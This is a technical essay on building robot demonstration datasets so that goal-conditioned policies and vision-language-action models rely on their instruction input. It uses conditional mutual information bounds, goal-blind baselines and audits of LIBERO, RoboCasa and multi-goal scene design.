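# Designing training scenes and data so that an agent has to use its goal input

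## When an agent can ignore its goal input

A goal-conditioned policy chooses actions based on an observation, such as a camera image, and a goal. Researchers write it as π(a | o, g), the probability of action a given observation o and goal g. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) traces the idea to a 1993 paper by Kaelbling. The goal can be a state the agent should reach, a target image, a set of coordinates or a sentence. Robots that take sentences as goals often run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy that maps images and an instruction to movements. Developers usually build VLAs on a pretrained vision-language model. Goal-conditioned policies are attractive because one network can do many jobs, and a person chooses the job by changing the goal input.

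Nothing in this arrangement forces the network to use its goal input. Suppose a household robot learns by imitation from 500 recordings. In each one, the camera shows a closed drawer, the instruction is "open the drawer", and a human operator steers the arm to the handle and pulls. The training algorithm adjusts the network to reduce the difference between its actions and the operator's. This could produce a network that pulls the handle because of the instruction, or one that pulls the handle of any closed drawer in view, whatever the instruction. Both make the same movements on the 500 recordings and so have the same error, which means training does not favor the one that uses the instruction. The difference shows only later, when somebody tells the robot to leave the drawer shut and it pulls the handle anyway. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently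 does something nobody asked for.

The drawer network has learned an observation shortcut, meaning that it infers the task from the scene instead of taking it from the goal input. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a method for training VLAs, calls this the vision shortcut. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which adds synthetic instructions to robot data, calls it posterior collapse. In its example, the most likely task given a picture of a chest of drawers is to open a drawer.

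Real datasets rarely contain only one instruction, but even a dataset with hundreds can have the drawer problem in every scene. Lian and colleagues blame the way people collect the data, with an operator repeating one task in a fixed scene, so that images of a cabinet almost always come with the instruction "open the cabinet" and images of a bottle with "pick up the bottle". Pooling many such collections may not help. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) attributes shortcuts in large robot policies to low diversity within each sub-dataset combined with large differences between them. If a policy can identify the sub-dataset from the look of the laboratory, it can also narrow down the task.

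Whether an agent uses its goal input matters for human oversight, because a written goal is one of the few parts of a trained agent that a person can read and edit without retraining it. Editing the goal gives control only if the agent acts on it. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) points out that behaviour that does not vary with the goal carries no information about which goal the agent was given, so a person could not identify the goal by watching the agent either.

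### How much the goal adds to the scene

Entropy, a measure from information theory written H, can quantify the drawer problem. It measures uncertainty in bits, which is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to determine an answer. If a scene always comes with the same instruction, the entropy of the instruction is 0. Two equally common instructions give 1 bit, four give 2 bits, and N give log₂ N. Unequal frequencies give less. If nine recordings in ten have the instruction "open the drawer" and the tenth has "pick up the bottle", the entropy is only about 0.47 bits.

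Conditional entropy, H(g | o), is the uncertainty about the goal that remains given the observation, averaged over the observations in the data. Conditional mutual information, I(a; g | o), is how much knowing the goal reduces uncertainty about the action when the observation is already known.

Conditioning on o matters. Suppose half the recordings in a dataset show a closed drawer with the instruction "open the drawer" and half show a bottle with "pick up the bottle". The instruction predicts which of the two movements follows, so I(a; g) = 1 bit. But the picture is already enough to predict the movement, so the instruction adds no information and I(a; g | o) = 0. This dataset would pass a check that only tested whether instructions match actions.

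Lian and colleagues derive a ceiling on this quantity in one line. By definition,

I(a; g | o) = H(g | o) − H(g | a, o).

The term H(g | o) is how uncertain the goal is when one knows the scene. The term H(g | a, o) is how uncertain it still is when one also knows the action. Since the entropy of a list of possible goals cannot be negative, the subtraction can only bring the total down:

I(a; g | o) ≤ H(g | o).

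Once the scene is known, the goal can add no more information about the action than the uncertainty that remains about the goal. If the scene determines the goal, that uncertainty is 0, so the goal adds no information about the action.

There is a matching ceiling on the action side. The uncertainty about the action and the goal together is the same whichever of them one learns first:

H(a, g | o) = H(a | o) + H(g | a, o) = H(g | o) + H(a | g, o).

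Moving terms across gives H(g | o) − H(g | a, o) = H(a | o) − H(a | g, o). The conditional mutual information therefore has a second form, and Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, set the two side by side:

I(a; g | o) = H(a | o) − H(a | g, o) ≤ H(a | o).

If the scene already determines the action, the goal adds no information about it, however many goals are possible. The last inequality needs a finite list of actions, such as "reach for the drawer" and "reach for the bottle". Robot commands are continuous numbers, and the entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative, but grouping the commands into distinct movements avoids this problem. The ceiling H(g | o) does not have this problem if the goals form a finite list.

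The action form also gives the amount by which ignoring the goal input raises the lowest average training penalty a policy can reach. With the standard penalty, −log₂ of the probability that the policy gave to the operator's action, that minimum is H(a | g, o) for a policy with both inputs and H(a | o) for a policy without the goal. The difference is exactly I(a; g | o), in bits per prediction. Xu and colleagues use this to argue that if H(g | o) is at most some small ε, a policy that sees only the images can come within ε of the best possible penalty. They think H(g | o) is this small in most VLA datasets, since a recording has many frames and one instruction, and recordings with different instructions seldom share similar frames.

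Ignoring the goal input lowers an agent's performance only if the scene is consistent with more than one goal and those goals call for different actions.

Two small examples illustrate both requirements. The drawer robot has one goal per scene, so H(g | o) = 0 and the penalty for ignoring the instruction is 0 bits. If we instead put a bottle beside the closed drawer and record "open the drawer" and "pick up the bottle" equally often from that same starting picture, then H(g | o) = 1 bit before the arm moves. The two goals require reaching in different directions, so the first action reveals the goal, which makes H(g | a, o) = 0 and I(a; g | o) = 1 bit. The penalty for ignoring the instruction is also 1 bit, because a policy that ignores it can do no better than give each movement probability one half, while a policy that uses it can reach a penalty of 0.

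Lian and colleagues give two example instructions from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot manipulation: "put bowl in drawer" and "put bowl on stove". If both instructions refer to the same bowl, the arm starts by picking it up either way. The goal is still 1 bit uncertain, but H(a | o) = 0 at that step, so the instruction provides 0 bits of information about the action. It provides 1 bit when the arm holds the bowl and has to move toward either the drawer or the stove. A moment like this, when different feasible goals call for different actions, is a decision point.

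A few frames later the value drops back to 0, because the picture now shows the bowl on its way to the stove. In a 100-frame recording with one decision point, where the instruction supplies 1 bit, the average penalty for ignoring the instruction is only 0.01 bits per frame. That is easy to miss on a training curve, yet a policy that ignores the instruction takes the bowl to the wrong place half the time. A small average penalty is therefore poor evidence that a policy follows instructions.

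Both ceilings can also be high while the quantity itself is 0. If somebody attached the two instructions to the recordings at random in the scene with the drawer and the bottle, the goal and the action would each be 1 bit uncertain, but knowing one would not help to guess the other. Variation in the actions adds to the quantity only if it is related to the goal. Operators who reach for the same bottle sometimes from the left and sometimes from the right raise H(a | o) without making the instruction more useful.

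### What the bounds do not settle

The analysis above covers the data and the penalty, so it shows what a policy gains by using the goal input. A trained network may use that input more or less than the gain suggests.

When the gain in a dataset is 0, Lian and colleagues write, the model in theory cannot learn any dependence between action and instruction beyond what the image already captures. That seems too strong. With the drawer robot, a network that uses the sentence and one that ignores it get the same training penalty, so the penalty alone does not determine which one training produces. Xu and colleagues argue that training ends up at the image-only policy because it is simpler. In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), largely the same group, also attribute the problem to training a randomly initialised action module, the part that turns the model's internal features into movements,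 together with the pretrained language model. These are arguments about how training usually goes, not proofs, but they are plausible, given that policies Lian and colleagues trained without any instructions still completed most tasks wherever each scene had a single task.

Training data that reward using the goal do not guarantee that an agent will use it. The clearest evidence comes from a pick-and-place test in *APT*. Each training scene held four objects drawn from a set of 25, with a randomly chosen target and a random layout, so the image alone did not reveal the target. Some policies learned movements from images alone before training with language, while others skipped this first stage. On objects absent from these training scenes, policies succeeded 84% of the time with the first stage and 56% without it. On familiar objects, the figures were 98% and 88%. These rates measure task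 completion, so part of the gain could come from better grasping. Still, a 28-point gap from a change in training procedure suggests that the scenes alone do not determine how well a policy follows instructions.

Training data can still affect how much a network uses its goal input. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) argue in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* that a policy can come to depend on its goal only when the goal adds information about what to do. To test a version of this claim, they replaced some of the training goals with unrelated states from the same dataset, which by design lowers I(a; g | o), the mutual information between action and goal given the observation. They then measured how much the network's action changed when they slightly changed the goal input. The action became less sensitive to the goal and more sensitive to the current state.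 They note that this sensitivity is a local measure and not an estimate of I(a; g | o).

An agent can use its goal input and still use it incorrectly. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove, for a person's goals and the trajectories that follow from them, that shuffling which goal leads to which outcome leaves the mutual information unchanged, even if no goal is then ever attained. The same holds for a robot dataset. If the labels "drawer" and "bottle" are swapped throughout, the instruction still provides 1 bit of information, but the robot will reliably do the wrong one of the two tasks. Glossop and colleagues, who build their method on raising I(a; g | o), describe the link between this quantity and instruction following as a simple conceptual model and call the precise relationship heuristic, which seems about right.

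### Five practices

Dataset builders have five main ways to keep the goal input useful to a policy. They can record several goals that are achievable from the same starting layout of objects, so that the image alone doesn't determine the task. They can add distractors, objects that are not the target of the current goal, so that a policy cannot succeed by reaching for the only object on the table. They can balance how often each goal is sampled in each scene, since a goal that accounts for nine in ten recordings of a scene leaves under half a bit of uncertainty for the instruction to resolve. Counterfactual relabeling pairs an existing observation with a goal that nobody pursued there and the action that would have served it. Hindsight relabeling replaces a trajectory's original goal with an outcome the trajectory reached, so even a failed attempt becomes a valid example of reaching some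 goal. However, Zhou and colleagues show that, under standard conditions, a goal taken from later in the trajectory never gives more information about the immediate action than a nearer one, and often gives less.

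## Measuring how much the scenes give away

A dataset builder can take four steps to measure how much of the task the scenes reveal: count the demonstrated goals in each layout, estimate H(g | o), train a policy without the goal input, and compare that policy's success with the full policy's and with chance. The first two steps need little beyond the recordings, so it makes sense to do them before the last two, which need training runs and robot or simulator time.

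### Counting goals per layout

A layout is the set of objects in a scene and their starting positions. The builder groups the recordings by layout and lists the goals that operators carried out in each group, leaving out goals that were feasible but never carried out. For example, a bottle beside the drawer makes "pick up the bottle" feasible, but if no operator picked it up from that layout, the data still pair the picture with a single instruction.

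Counting instructions over the whole dataset is easier, but it measures something different. Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues (2026), in *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*, analysed the text of several widely used robot datasets and found that fewer than 2% of the instructions in each were distinct. LIBERO has 112 distinct instructions among about 6,500. RT-1, a large set of kitchen recordings, has 577, which use only 49 different words. The percentages do not seem to be per episode. The published figure for RT-1 is 0.02%, based on 3.7 million instructions, but Lian and colleagues list 79,499 episodes, which would give about 0.7%. *MolmoAct2* (2026), a paper on robot policies, reports 104 instructions for 39,350 episodes in another dataset, or almost 400 episodes per instruction.

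The number of goals that share a scene is what matters, so repeated sentences are not a problem in themselves. Wanna and colleagues looked only at text, so you can't tell this number from their figures. Their most useful result here is a count of which verbs occur with which objects. In RT-1, "pick up" often occurs with the banana but "move" never does, so a policy that has identified the banana as its target can ignore the verb.

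Paraphrases also distort the count. In *MolmoAct2*, a vision-language model rewrote the labels of a collection of robot datasets, which raised the share of unique labels from 22% to 46%. The recorded actions and layouts did not change, so a policy has no more goals to choose between. The builder should therefore group instructions by meaning before counting them, and repair or discard labels such as "Test run", which crowd-sourced datasets sometimes contain.

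### Estimating the remaining uncertainty

The builder uses the counts to compute the entropy of the goals in each layout, then averages over layouts, weighting each by its share of the recordings. Suppose 300 recordings are divided equally among three layouts. Operators pursued two goals equally often in the first layout, split 90 to 10 between two goals in the second, and always pursued the same goal in the third. The entropies are 1, 0.47 and 0 bits, and the average is 0.49 bits.

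This average is an upper bound on H(g | o), because a camera image shows more than the layout, and extra information cannot increase the average uncertainty about the goal. To estimate how far the true value lies below the bound, the builder can train a classifier to predict the goal from the first frame of a recording, since later frames show the arm already moving toward the goal, and test it on recordings it has not seen. The classifier's average penalty, −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true goal, is at least H(g | o), apart from sampling error, because no predictor does better on average than one that knows the true probabilities. A low penalty is therefore strong evidence that the scenes reveal the goal, but a high one may only mean that the classifier is poor.

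Lian and colleagues' estimate shows how loose such a bound can be. On LIBERO-Goal, one of LIBERO's suites, they had the language model inside a policy score the true instruction given the image. The penalty was 8.51 nats per token for a standard policy and 9.47 for one trained with their method (a nat is about 1.44 bits). They read the higher figure as a sign that their method preserves uncertainty about the task. But the suite has ten instructions, so the uncertainty about the entire sentence cannot exceed ln 10, or 2.3 nats. Both figures mostly reflect how badly the model predicts wording. H(g | o) is also a property of the data, which were the same for both policies, so their method could not have changed it.

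### The ceiling on a goal-blind policy

A goal-blind baseline is a policy trained without the goal input, on the same recordings and with the same architecture as the full policy. The builder usually replaces the goal with a constant. Training without the goal from the start is important because blanking the instruction of a finished policy tests how much information that policy uses from the scenes, which may be less than they contain.

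How well could such a policy do? Take one layout with k goals, and let pᵢ be the share of test episodes that have goal i. The policy behaves the same way whichever goal the tester sets, so there is a fixed probability qᵢ that its episode achieves goal i. Its success rate is

p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₖqₖ.

If an episode can achieve only one goal, the q's add up to at most 1, so a goal-blind policy's success rate cannot exceed the largest of the p's. Such a policy does best by always pursuing the most common goal. When the k goals are equally frequent, every pᵢ is 1/k, so the policy succeeds at most 1/k of the time.

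The overall ceiling for several layouts is the average of their ceilings, weighted by the number of test episodes in each. The three layouts in the example above have ceilings of 50%, 90% and 100%, so a goal-blind policy could reach 80% if the test episodes have the same mix of goals as the recordings. A policy can therefore ignore the goal and still often succeed, even when the layout leaves half a bit of uncertainty about it. A classifier that guesses the goal from the layout could also reach at most 80% accuracy.

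The derivation assumes that an episode achieves only one goal. A policy that turned on the stove and then put the bowl on the plate would succeed at either task, and could beat the ceiling even if the scene gave no information about the goal. A policy is unlikely to learn this from recordings that stop after one task, but a builder should check whether achieving one goal also achieves another.

The ceiling is also what "chance" should mean here. Researchers often compare an agent with one that acts at random, which can make a goal-blind agent look skilful. Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) made this point in *Shifting the Baseline* for agents that navigate simulated buildings by following instructions or answering questions. They retrained published models with one input at a time replaced by zeros. In one test, a question told the agent to approach a fridge, a garbage can or a microwave.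 In familiar kitchens, 100 random actions succeeded 2% of the time, an agent that never saw the question 36%, and the full model 78%. If the three appliances came up equally often, 36% is about what an agent would get by always heading for the same one.

In other tests the full model had little or no advantage over the agent without language. In Room-to-Room, where the agent follows a written route through images of real homes, the full model reached 27% in familiar houses and the agent without the route 21%. On a question-answering benchmark, the agent that did not know the question stopped slightly closer to the target than the full model, 4.11 metres away compared with 4.17. Thomason and colleagues recommended reporting an agent without language and an agent without vision alongside every new model. The agent without vision detects the opposite leak, where the instruction alone reveals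 the route. In unfamiliar houses on Room-to-Room, it beat the full model, 22% to 20%.

### The audit on LIBERO

LIBERO is a good benchmark for trying the audit because its suites differ so much. According to *DIVA* (2026), the full benchmark has 130 tasks, but researchers usually evaluate robot policies on 40 of them: LIBERO-Spatial, LIBERO-Object, LIBERO-Goal and ten multi-step tasks known as LIBERO-Long. The counts come from *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026), which parsed the files that specify each task's scene and success condition.

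LIBERO-Goal puts all ten tasks in one scene with the same objects. The tasks include turning on the stove, opening the middle drawer of the cabinet and putting the wine bottle on the rack. The robot could do any of them from the same starting picture, so the instruction has to supply the goal. If the ten goals are equally frequent, the starting picture leaves log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits of uncertainty about the goal, and a policy that ignores the instruction can pick the right one at most 10% of the time.

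In LIBERO-Object the robot always puts an item in a basket, and the instruction specifies only which item. The suite has ten scenes with one task each, and Xie and Alanwar (2026) point out in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* that each target comes with its own arrangement of other objects, which predicts the task. H(g | o) is therefore 0, and the ceiling without the instruction is 100%.

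LIBERO-Long has ten tasks in nine scenes. Eight scenes have one task each. The ninth, a living room, has two, and the instruction determines whether the robot should put the soup and tomato sauce in the basket or the cream cheese and butter. The scene therefore leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the task in a fifth of the episodes, or 0.2 bits on average, and a policy that ignores the instruction can succeed in at most 90% of episodes.

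Grouping LIBERO-Spatial's recordings by scene or by object list underestimates how well a policy can do without the instruction. The suite's ten tasks share one scene and one set of objects, including two identical black bowls. In each task, the robot must put a particular bowl on the plate, and the instruction identifies that bowl by its position relative to a landmark. Either grouping therefore puts ten goals in one group and predicts a ceiling of 10%, the same as for LIBERO-Goal. But the objects start in a different arrangement in each task, and all of a task's demonstrations come from its own arrangement, so a policy can learn which bowl to reach for in each arrangement without the instruction. Grouped by layout, the suite has one goal per group and a ceiling of 100%. Trinh and colleagues list "which of two identical bowls" as what language must supply in this suite. That correctly describes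 what the instruction means, but a policy can get the same information from the picture.

Lian and colleagues trained two versions of a VLA built on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL, one with instructions and one with the instructions masked. They trained the masked version, a goal-blind baseline, on all four suites together and tested it on each.

| Suite | Scenes | Goals per layout | Uncertainty about the goal | Goal-blind ceiling | Goal-blind success | Success with instructions |
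|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 1 | 10 | 3.32 bits | 10% | 9.8% | 97.4% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 1 | 1 | 0 bits | 100% | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| LIBERO-Object | 10 | 1 | 0 bits | 100% | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| LIBERO-Long | 9 | 1, except for one layout with 2 | 0.2 bits | 90% | 86.0% | 92.0% |

The results fit the counts closely. The goal-blind policy succeeded 71.4% of the time averaged over the suites, but that average isn't representative of any single suite. A benchmark score on LIBERO-Object is almost no evidence that a policy understands instructions.

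Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, found the same pattern with a very different policy, which has 49 million parameters and no large language model. Removing the language input cut success on LIBERO-Goal from 95.8% to 9.2%, but lowered it by at most 11.2 points on any other suite. They also trained the policy to classify the task from its visual features. Without language, it classified 8.6% of LIBERO-Goal episodes correctly from the first frame, and on every suite this accuracy was close to the success rate without language. This suggests that a first-frame classifier can estimate the goal-blind policy's success rate when test episodes take a lot of time or money, at least where the robot has the skill to complete most tasks.

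### Larger and messier datasets

Lian and colleagues ran the same comparison on RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark. They trained on recordings of a humanoid robot at a tabletop and tested on 24 tasks. The goal-blind policy succeeded 44.6% of the time and the full policy 47.8%. With 50 trials per task, the sampling error on the difference is about 2 points, so the 3-point gap is hard to distinguish from no gap. That would mean the scenes reveal nearly everything about the goal.

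The results for individual tasks make that less certain. On the task of moving an object from a plate to a bowl, the goal-blind policy succeeded 26% of the time and the full policy 60%. Over the four tasks that begin with an object on a plate, the figures were 42.0% and 58.5%. Over the six tasks that end with closing a door or drawer, the goal-blind policy did slightly better, 54.0% to 50.3%. Results for single tasks are noisy at 50 trials each, but noise can't easily explain a difference as large as the first. A builder should therefore compare the two policies by layout or group of tasks, because a small average gap can hide a group in which the instruction matters a great deal.

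In their remaining experiment, Lian and colleagues trained both policies on real recordings from two datasets, BridgeDataV2 and Fractal, which cover more varied scenes. The goal-blind policy reached a training loss of 0.13 and the full policy 0.08. They tested both in SimplerEnv, a simulator meant to predict how policies trained on real recordings perform. The full policy succeeded 55.2% of the time, while they report the goal-blind policy's success rate only as near 0%.

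They call the two losses comparable, though one is about 60% higher than the other. The experiment still shows how little an auditor can learn from a loss. Their loss is a squared error on robot movements, so there is no simple way to convert the extra 0.05 into a number of wrong choices. It is also an average over all frames, which hides the few decision points, as in the earlier 100-frame example. During a test, no operator moves the arm the right way, so the goal-blind policy has to get past each decision point by itself. Measuring the loss separately at decision points would help, but running both policies is better.

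SimplerEnv looks different from the training recordings, so the goal-blind policy may have scored near zero because cues it relied on were missing. Lian and colleagues suggest lighting and background features as possible cues but did not test which ones the policy used. The full policy faced the same change in appearance and still succeeded more than half the time, so the instruction clearly helped. It is unknown how much of the 55-point gap comes from ambiguous scenes and how much from lost cues.

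### Ways the audit can mislead

Cues like these can make the count by layout too optimistic. Suppose an operator records "open the drawer" in the morning and "pick up the bottle" in the afternoon, at the same table with the same objects in the same places. The count gives two goals in one layout, 1 bit of uncertainty and a ceiling of 50%. But the sunlight on the table identifies the goal in every frame, so H(g | o) is 0. Moving the camera between sessions would have the same effect, as would starting the arm from the left for one task and from the right for the other.

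A goal-blind policy that beats the ceiling is the warning sign here, as it would be for an auditor who had grouped LIBERO-Spatial by scene. But the policy will beat the ceiling only if the test reproduces the cue. If the builder tests in the evening, the goal-blind policy scores 50% or below and the data look sound, although the full policy may also have learned to rely on the sunlight. The first-frame classifier detects such cues more reliably, provided that its test recordings come from the same sessions as its training recordings. If it predicts the goal better than the layout allows, the builder can look for the cue by training more classifiers on only the robot's joint angles, or on images with the objects masked out.

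Weak motor skills can also distort the comparison. If a policy that pursues the right goal completes it only half the time, the full policy scores about 50%, and on k equally frequent goals the goal-blind policy scores about half of 1/k. The gap between the scores shrinks, although the scenes give away just as much about the goal. Dividing the goal-blind score by the full score corrects for this if both policies are equally skilled. The ratio is 0.10 on LIBERO-Goal, which is exactly 1/k, and 0.93 on RoboCasa. A policy can use its instructions and still score low. One of Chen and colleagues' variants, with a different vision network, always identified the task from the first frame when it had the instruction, but succeeded on only 37% of LIBERO-Goal episodes.

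A policy doesn't always take a shortcut that the audit finds. Xie and Alanwar painted a coloured square in the corner of every training image in the LIBERO-Goal recordings, with one colour per task. This reduces H(g | o) to 0, and a goal-blind baseline would presumably have learned to use the colour. They then fine-tuned OpenVLA, an existing VLA, on these images and their instructions. When the square and the instruction named different tasks, the policy carried out the instruction 92% of the time, compared with 93% for a policy that had never seen the squares. Their explanation is that the pretrained model could already use the instruction to fit the recordings, so training had little left to gain from the square. This result covers one model and one kind of cue, and a policy that couldn't already use the instruction might well have learned the colours.

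## Putting several feasible goals in each scene

If the audit finds layouts in which operators carried out only one goal, the most direct remedy is to record demonstrations of other goals in those layouts, as in LIBERO-Goal, which has ten tasks in a single scene.

### From a layout to a list of goals

The builder fixes the objects and their positions, then lists every object the robot can pick up, every place it can put one, and every other action the scene allows. Suppose a table holds a bowl, a bottle, a cup and a block, and the robot can put things on a plate, on a shelf or in an open drawer. Four objects and three destinations give 12 goals. If the bottle is too tall for the drawer and the block is already on the plate, 10 remain, and closing the drawer makes 11.

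Operators then demonstrate several of these goals, returning the objects and the arm to the same starting positions each time. They should mix up the order of the goals so that the time of day doesn't predict the goal.

Hou and Zhao (2026) followed this procedure for LIBERO's existing scenes in *LangGap*. They listed every combination of object, destination, spatial description and drawer action that made physical sense. They kept a task only if the simulated robot could grasp the object and reach the destination, and if the simulator could detect success. This produced 59 new tasks: 28 in LIBERO-Spatial's layouts, 22 in LIBERO-Object's and 9 in LIBERO-Goal's.

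Feasibility checks get harder at scale. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents RoboTwin-IF, a task generator for a simulated two-armed robot. The generator fixes the layout before choosing among the goals, so object positions cannot reveal which goal is active. A motion planner has to find a collision-free grasp for every goal in the scene. A scripted controller then attempts each task three times, and each attempt is checked against the success conditions of all the scene's goals. A task stays in the dataset only if at least two attempts achieve the instructed goal and no other. The 1/k ceiling on a goal-blind policy depends on this last check. About a third of the candidate tasks passed (68,214 of 208,155), even though the generator had already removed many combinations that could not work. A builder who plans for 12 goals per layout without testing them may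 end up with far fewer that are feasible.

### Play data and paired images

Roboticists already had an easier way to get many goals from one scene. In *Learning Latent Plans from Play* (2019), Lynch and colleagues put a simulated robot arm in front of a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a block and three buttons that controlled lights. An operator steered the arm without a list of tasks, repeatedly choosing a state and then bringing it about. Lynch and colleagues stress that this "play" is deliberate, not random movement. Mees and colleagues' CALVIN benchmark (2022) uses the same kind of recording and labels part of it with sentences.

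The operator starts each action from wherever the last one left the desk, so similar pictures recur before different actions. A closed drawer with a block beside it might come before opening the drawer one time and pushing the block another, so the picture alone wouldn't reveal the goal. But nobody controls how often each goal follows each picture, and an operator with fixed habits could make the next goal easy to guess.

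The builder also has to work out afterwards what the goals were. A common method cuts the recording into short windows and treats the last state of each window as its goal. *PLATO* (2022), a method for learning from play, warns that this can match behaviour to the wrong goal, for example when a window ends while the arm is still moving toward the drawer. Another difficulty, described in *DreamFormer* (2026), is that several behaviours can connect the same start and goal. For example, an operator can place, toss or bounce a ball into a cup. This variation doesn't make the goal input more useful.

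Models that answer questions about images had a similar problem. They neglected the picture because they could often guess the answer from the question alone. For the dataset VQA v2 (2017), Goyal and colleagues asked people to find a second, similar image for which the same question had a different answer. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer both times, so it gets at least one wrong. A robot dataset with several goals per layout applies the same idea by keeping the picture fixed and changing the instruction.

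### Which goals to record, and from how many layouts

If the 12 goals on the table are equally frequent, they provide log₂ 12 = 3.58 bits of uncertainty. When the arm starts to move, the agent needs 2 bits from the instruction to choose which of four objects to reach for. Once the arm holds the object, the agent needs another 1.58 bits to choose which of three destinations to go to.

A poorly chosen subset of goals can remove the uncertainty about the destination. Suppose operators record only four goals: bowl to plate, bottle to shelf, cup to drawer and block to shelf. The four goals still give 2 bits of uncertainty, but the object now determines the destination, so a policy can choose where to go from what the gripper holds and ignore the rest of the instruction. If operators instead record each object with two destinations, there are eight goals and 3 bits of uncertainty, 1 of which remains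 when the policy chooses the destination. The other four combinations can then be used to test whether the policy follows instructions it has never seen.

Goals that diverge late are also harder to test, because a policy has to get through the early part of the task before it reaches the choice. *InstructMove* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured success at each stage in scenes with several possible objects and destinations. The paper's fine-tuned version of π0.5 (pi-0.5), a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, reached the instructed object in 88% of episodes, lifted it in 48% and reached the instructed destination in 37%. Roughly three quarters of the successful lifts therefore led to the right destination, which the final success rate of 36% doesn't show.

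With a fixed number of recordings, a builder also has to choose between more goals per layout and more layouts. For example, 1,200 recordings could cover 12 goals in each of 10 layouts, ten times each, or two goals in each of 600 layouts, once each. The 10 layouts look better by the audit's measure, because they leave 3.58 bits of uncertainty about the goal and the 600 layouts leave only 1 bit. But the 10 layouts contain only 120 pairs of layout and instruction, and a network can memorise a movement for each. Across 600 layouts the bottle appears in hundreds of places, so no single movement works for "pick up the bottle" and the policy has to find the bottle.

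*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* also supports variety, since it attributes shortcuts partly to low diversity within sub-datasets. I would guess that a builder gains most by adding a second goal to many layouts before adding a twelfth to a few, because one extra goal already halves what a policy can achieve by ignoring the instruction. A direct test would fix the number of recordings and vary how they are split between more layouts and more goals per layout. The datasets below differ in too many other ways to replace such a test.

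### What π0.5 did with new goals in old scenes

Hou and Zhao tested π0.5 on LIBERO's 40 usual tasks and on their 59 new ones, with 20 episodes per task. It succeeded in 93.8% of episodes on the usual tasks and 21.4% on the new ones, which start from the same layouts as the usual tasks. Three other VLAs scored between 2.7% and 8.6% on the new tasks, but they failed more than half of the usual ones, so weak motor skills explain part of their scores.

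Breaking the π0.5 results down by suite shows where the failures were:

| What the new instruction changed | LIBERO-Spatial | LIBERO-Goal | LIBERO-Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object | 1.9% (8 tasks) | 33.8% (8 tasks) | 37.7% (22 tasks) |
| The destination | 0% (12 tasks) | 0% (1 task) | none |
| Which of two identical bowls | 11.0% (5 tasks) | none | none |
| The action, to opening a drawer | 31.7% (3 tasks) | none | none |

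Hou and Zhao conclude that π0.5 neglects destinations more than any other part of the instruction, but their results by suite make that doubtful. The model failed all 260 episodes on the 13 tasks with a changed destination and had a 29.3% success rate on tasks with a changed object. However, 12 of the 13 destination tasks are in LIBERO-Spatial, where the model also failed almost every task with a changed object. Almost all its successes on changed-object tasks came from the other two suites. The one destination task outside LIBERO-Spatial also scored 0 out of 20, but one task is not enough to separate the effect of the destination from the effect of the suite.

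Policies that fail these tasks usually carry out the task they learned for the scene. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, changed the object named in LIBERO-Object instructions to another object in the same scene. The four policies they tested still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials. On a real robot, π0.5 picked up the original object in 74.2% of trials and the newly named one in 5.8%. In simulation, it completed the new instruction in 11.5% of trials, compared with 37.7% in Hou and Zhao's test on the same suite. The two groups chose their tasks differently and may have used different copies of the model, so the exact rate is uncertain, but both results are far below the scores on the original instructions.

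### Does adding goals help?

Hou and Zhao next used a scripted controller to record demonstrations for 16 of their new tasks, then trained π0.5 on them in five runs. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The single-task run lasted 20,000 training steps, and the other four lasted 200,000 each.

| Run | Trained on | Recordings | Tested on | Episodes | Before | After |
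|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 task | 1 new | 56 | the same task | 10 | 3.75% | 90% |
| 6 tasks | 1 usual, 5 new | 300 | the 5 new | 50 | 0% | 28% |
| 45 tasks | 40 usual, 5 new | about 2,000 | the same 5 new | 50 | 0% | 4% |
| 16 tasks | 16 new | about 2,400 | the 16 new | 80 | 26.2% | 6.2% |
| 56 tasks | 40 usual, 16 new | 4,093 | the same 16 new | 80 | 26.2% | 27.5% |

The 90% result shows only that the model can learn the movement. With one task, the model doesn't need the instruction to choose what to do, and Hou and Zhao themselves attribute the result to memorisation.

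Their main claim is that the usual recordings dilute the effect of the new ones. The success rate on five new tasks was 28% (14 of 50 episodes) when they were trained with one usual task, and 4% (2 of 50) when they were trained with all 40. This difference is too large to be luck in the test episodes alone, but each configuration seems to have had only one training run, so some of it could come from variation between runs.

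Dilution could also mean either that the policy learned to ignore its instruction from the usual recordings, which have one goal for most layouts, or that it was trained less on the new tasks. The new tasks made up about five sixths of the recordings in the 6-task run. In the 45-task run, they made up about an eighth, if each new task again had about 50 recordings. Both runs lasted 200,000 steps, so each new recording got roughly a seventh as much training in the larger run. That alone might explain the drop, and adding any other set of recordings might have had the same effect.

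The runs with 16 new tasks don't fit the dilution account. One of them used no recordings of the usual tasks, yet the policy succeeded in only 5 of 80 episodes (6.2%). Hou and Zhao explain the fall from 26.2% to 6.2% by saying that the model lost familiar patterns from the usual tasks, which had helped it with similar new ones. In the 56-task run, the new tasks made up 59% of the recordings, but the policy succeeded in only 3 of 45 episodes (6.7%) on the new LIBERO-Spatial tasks.

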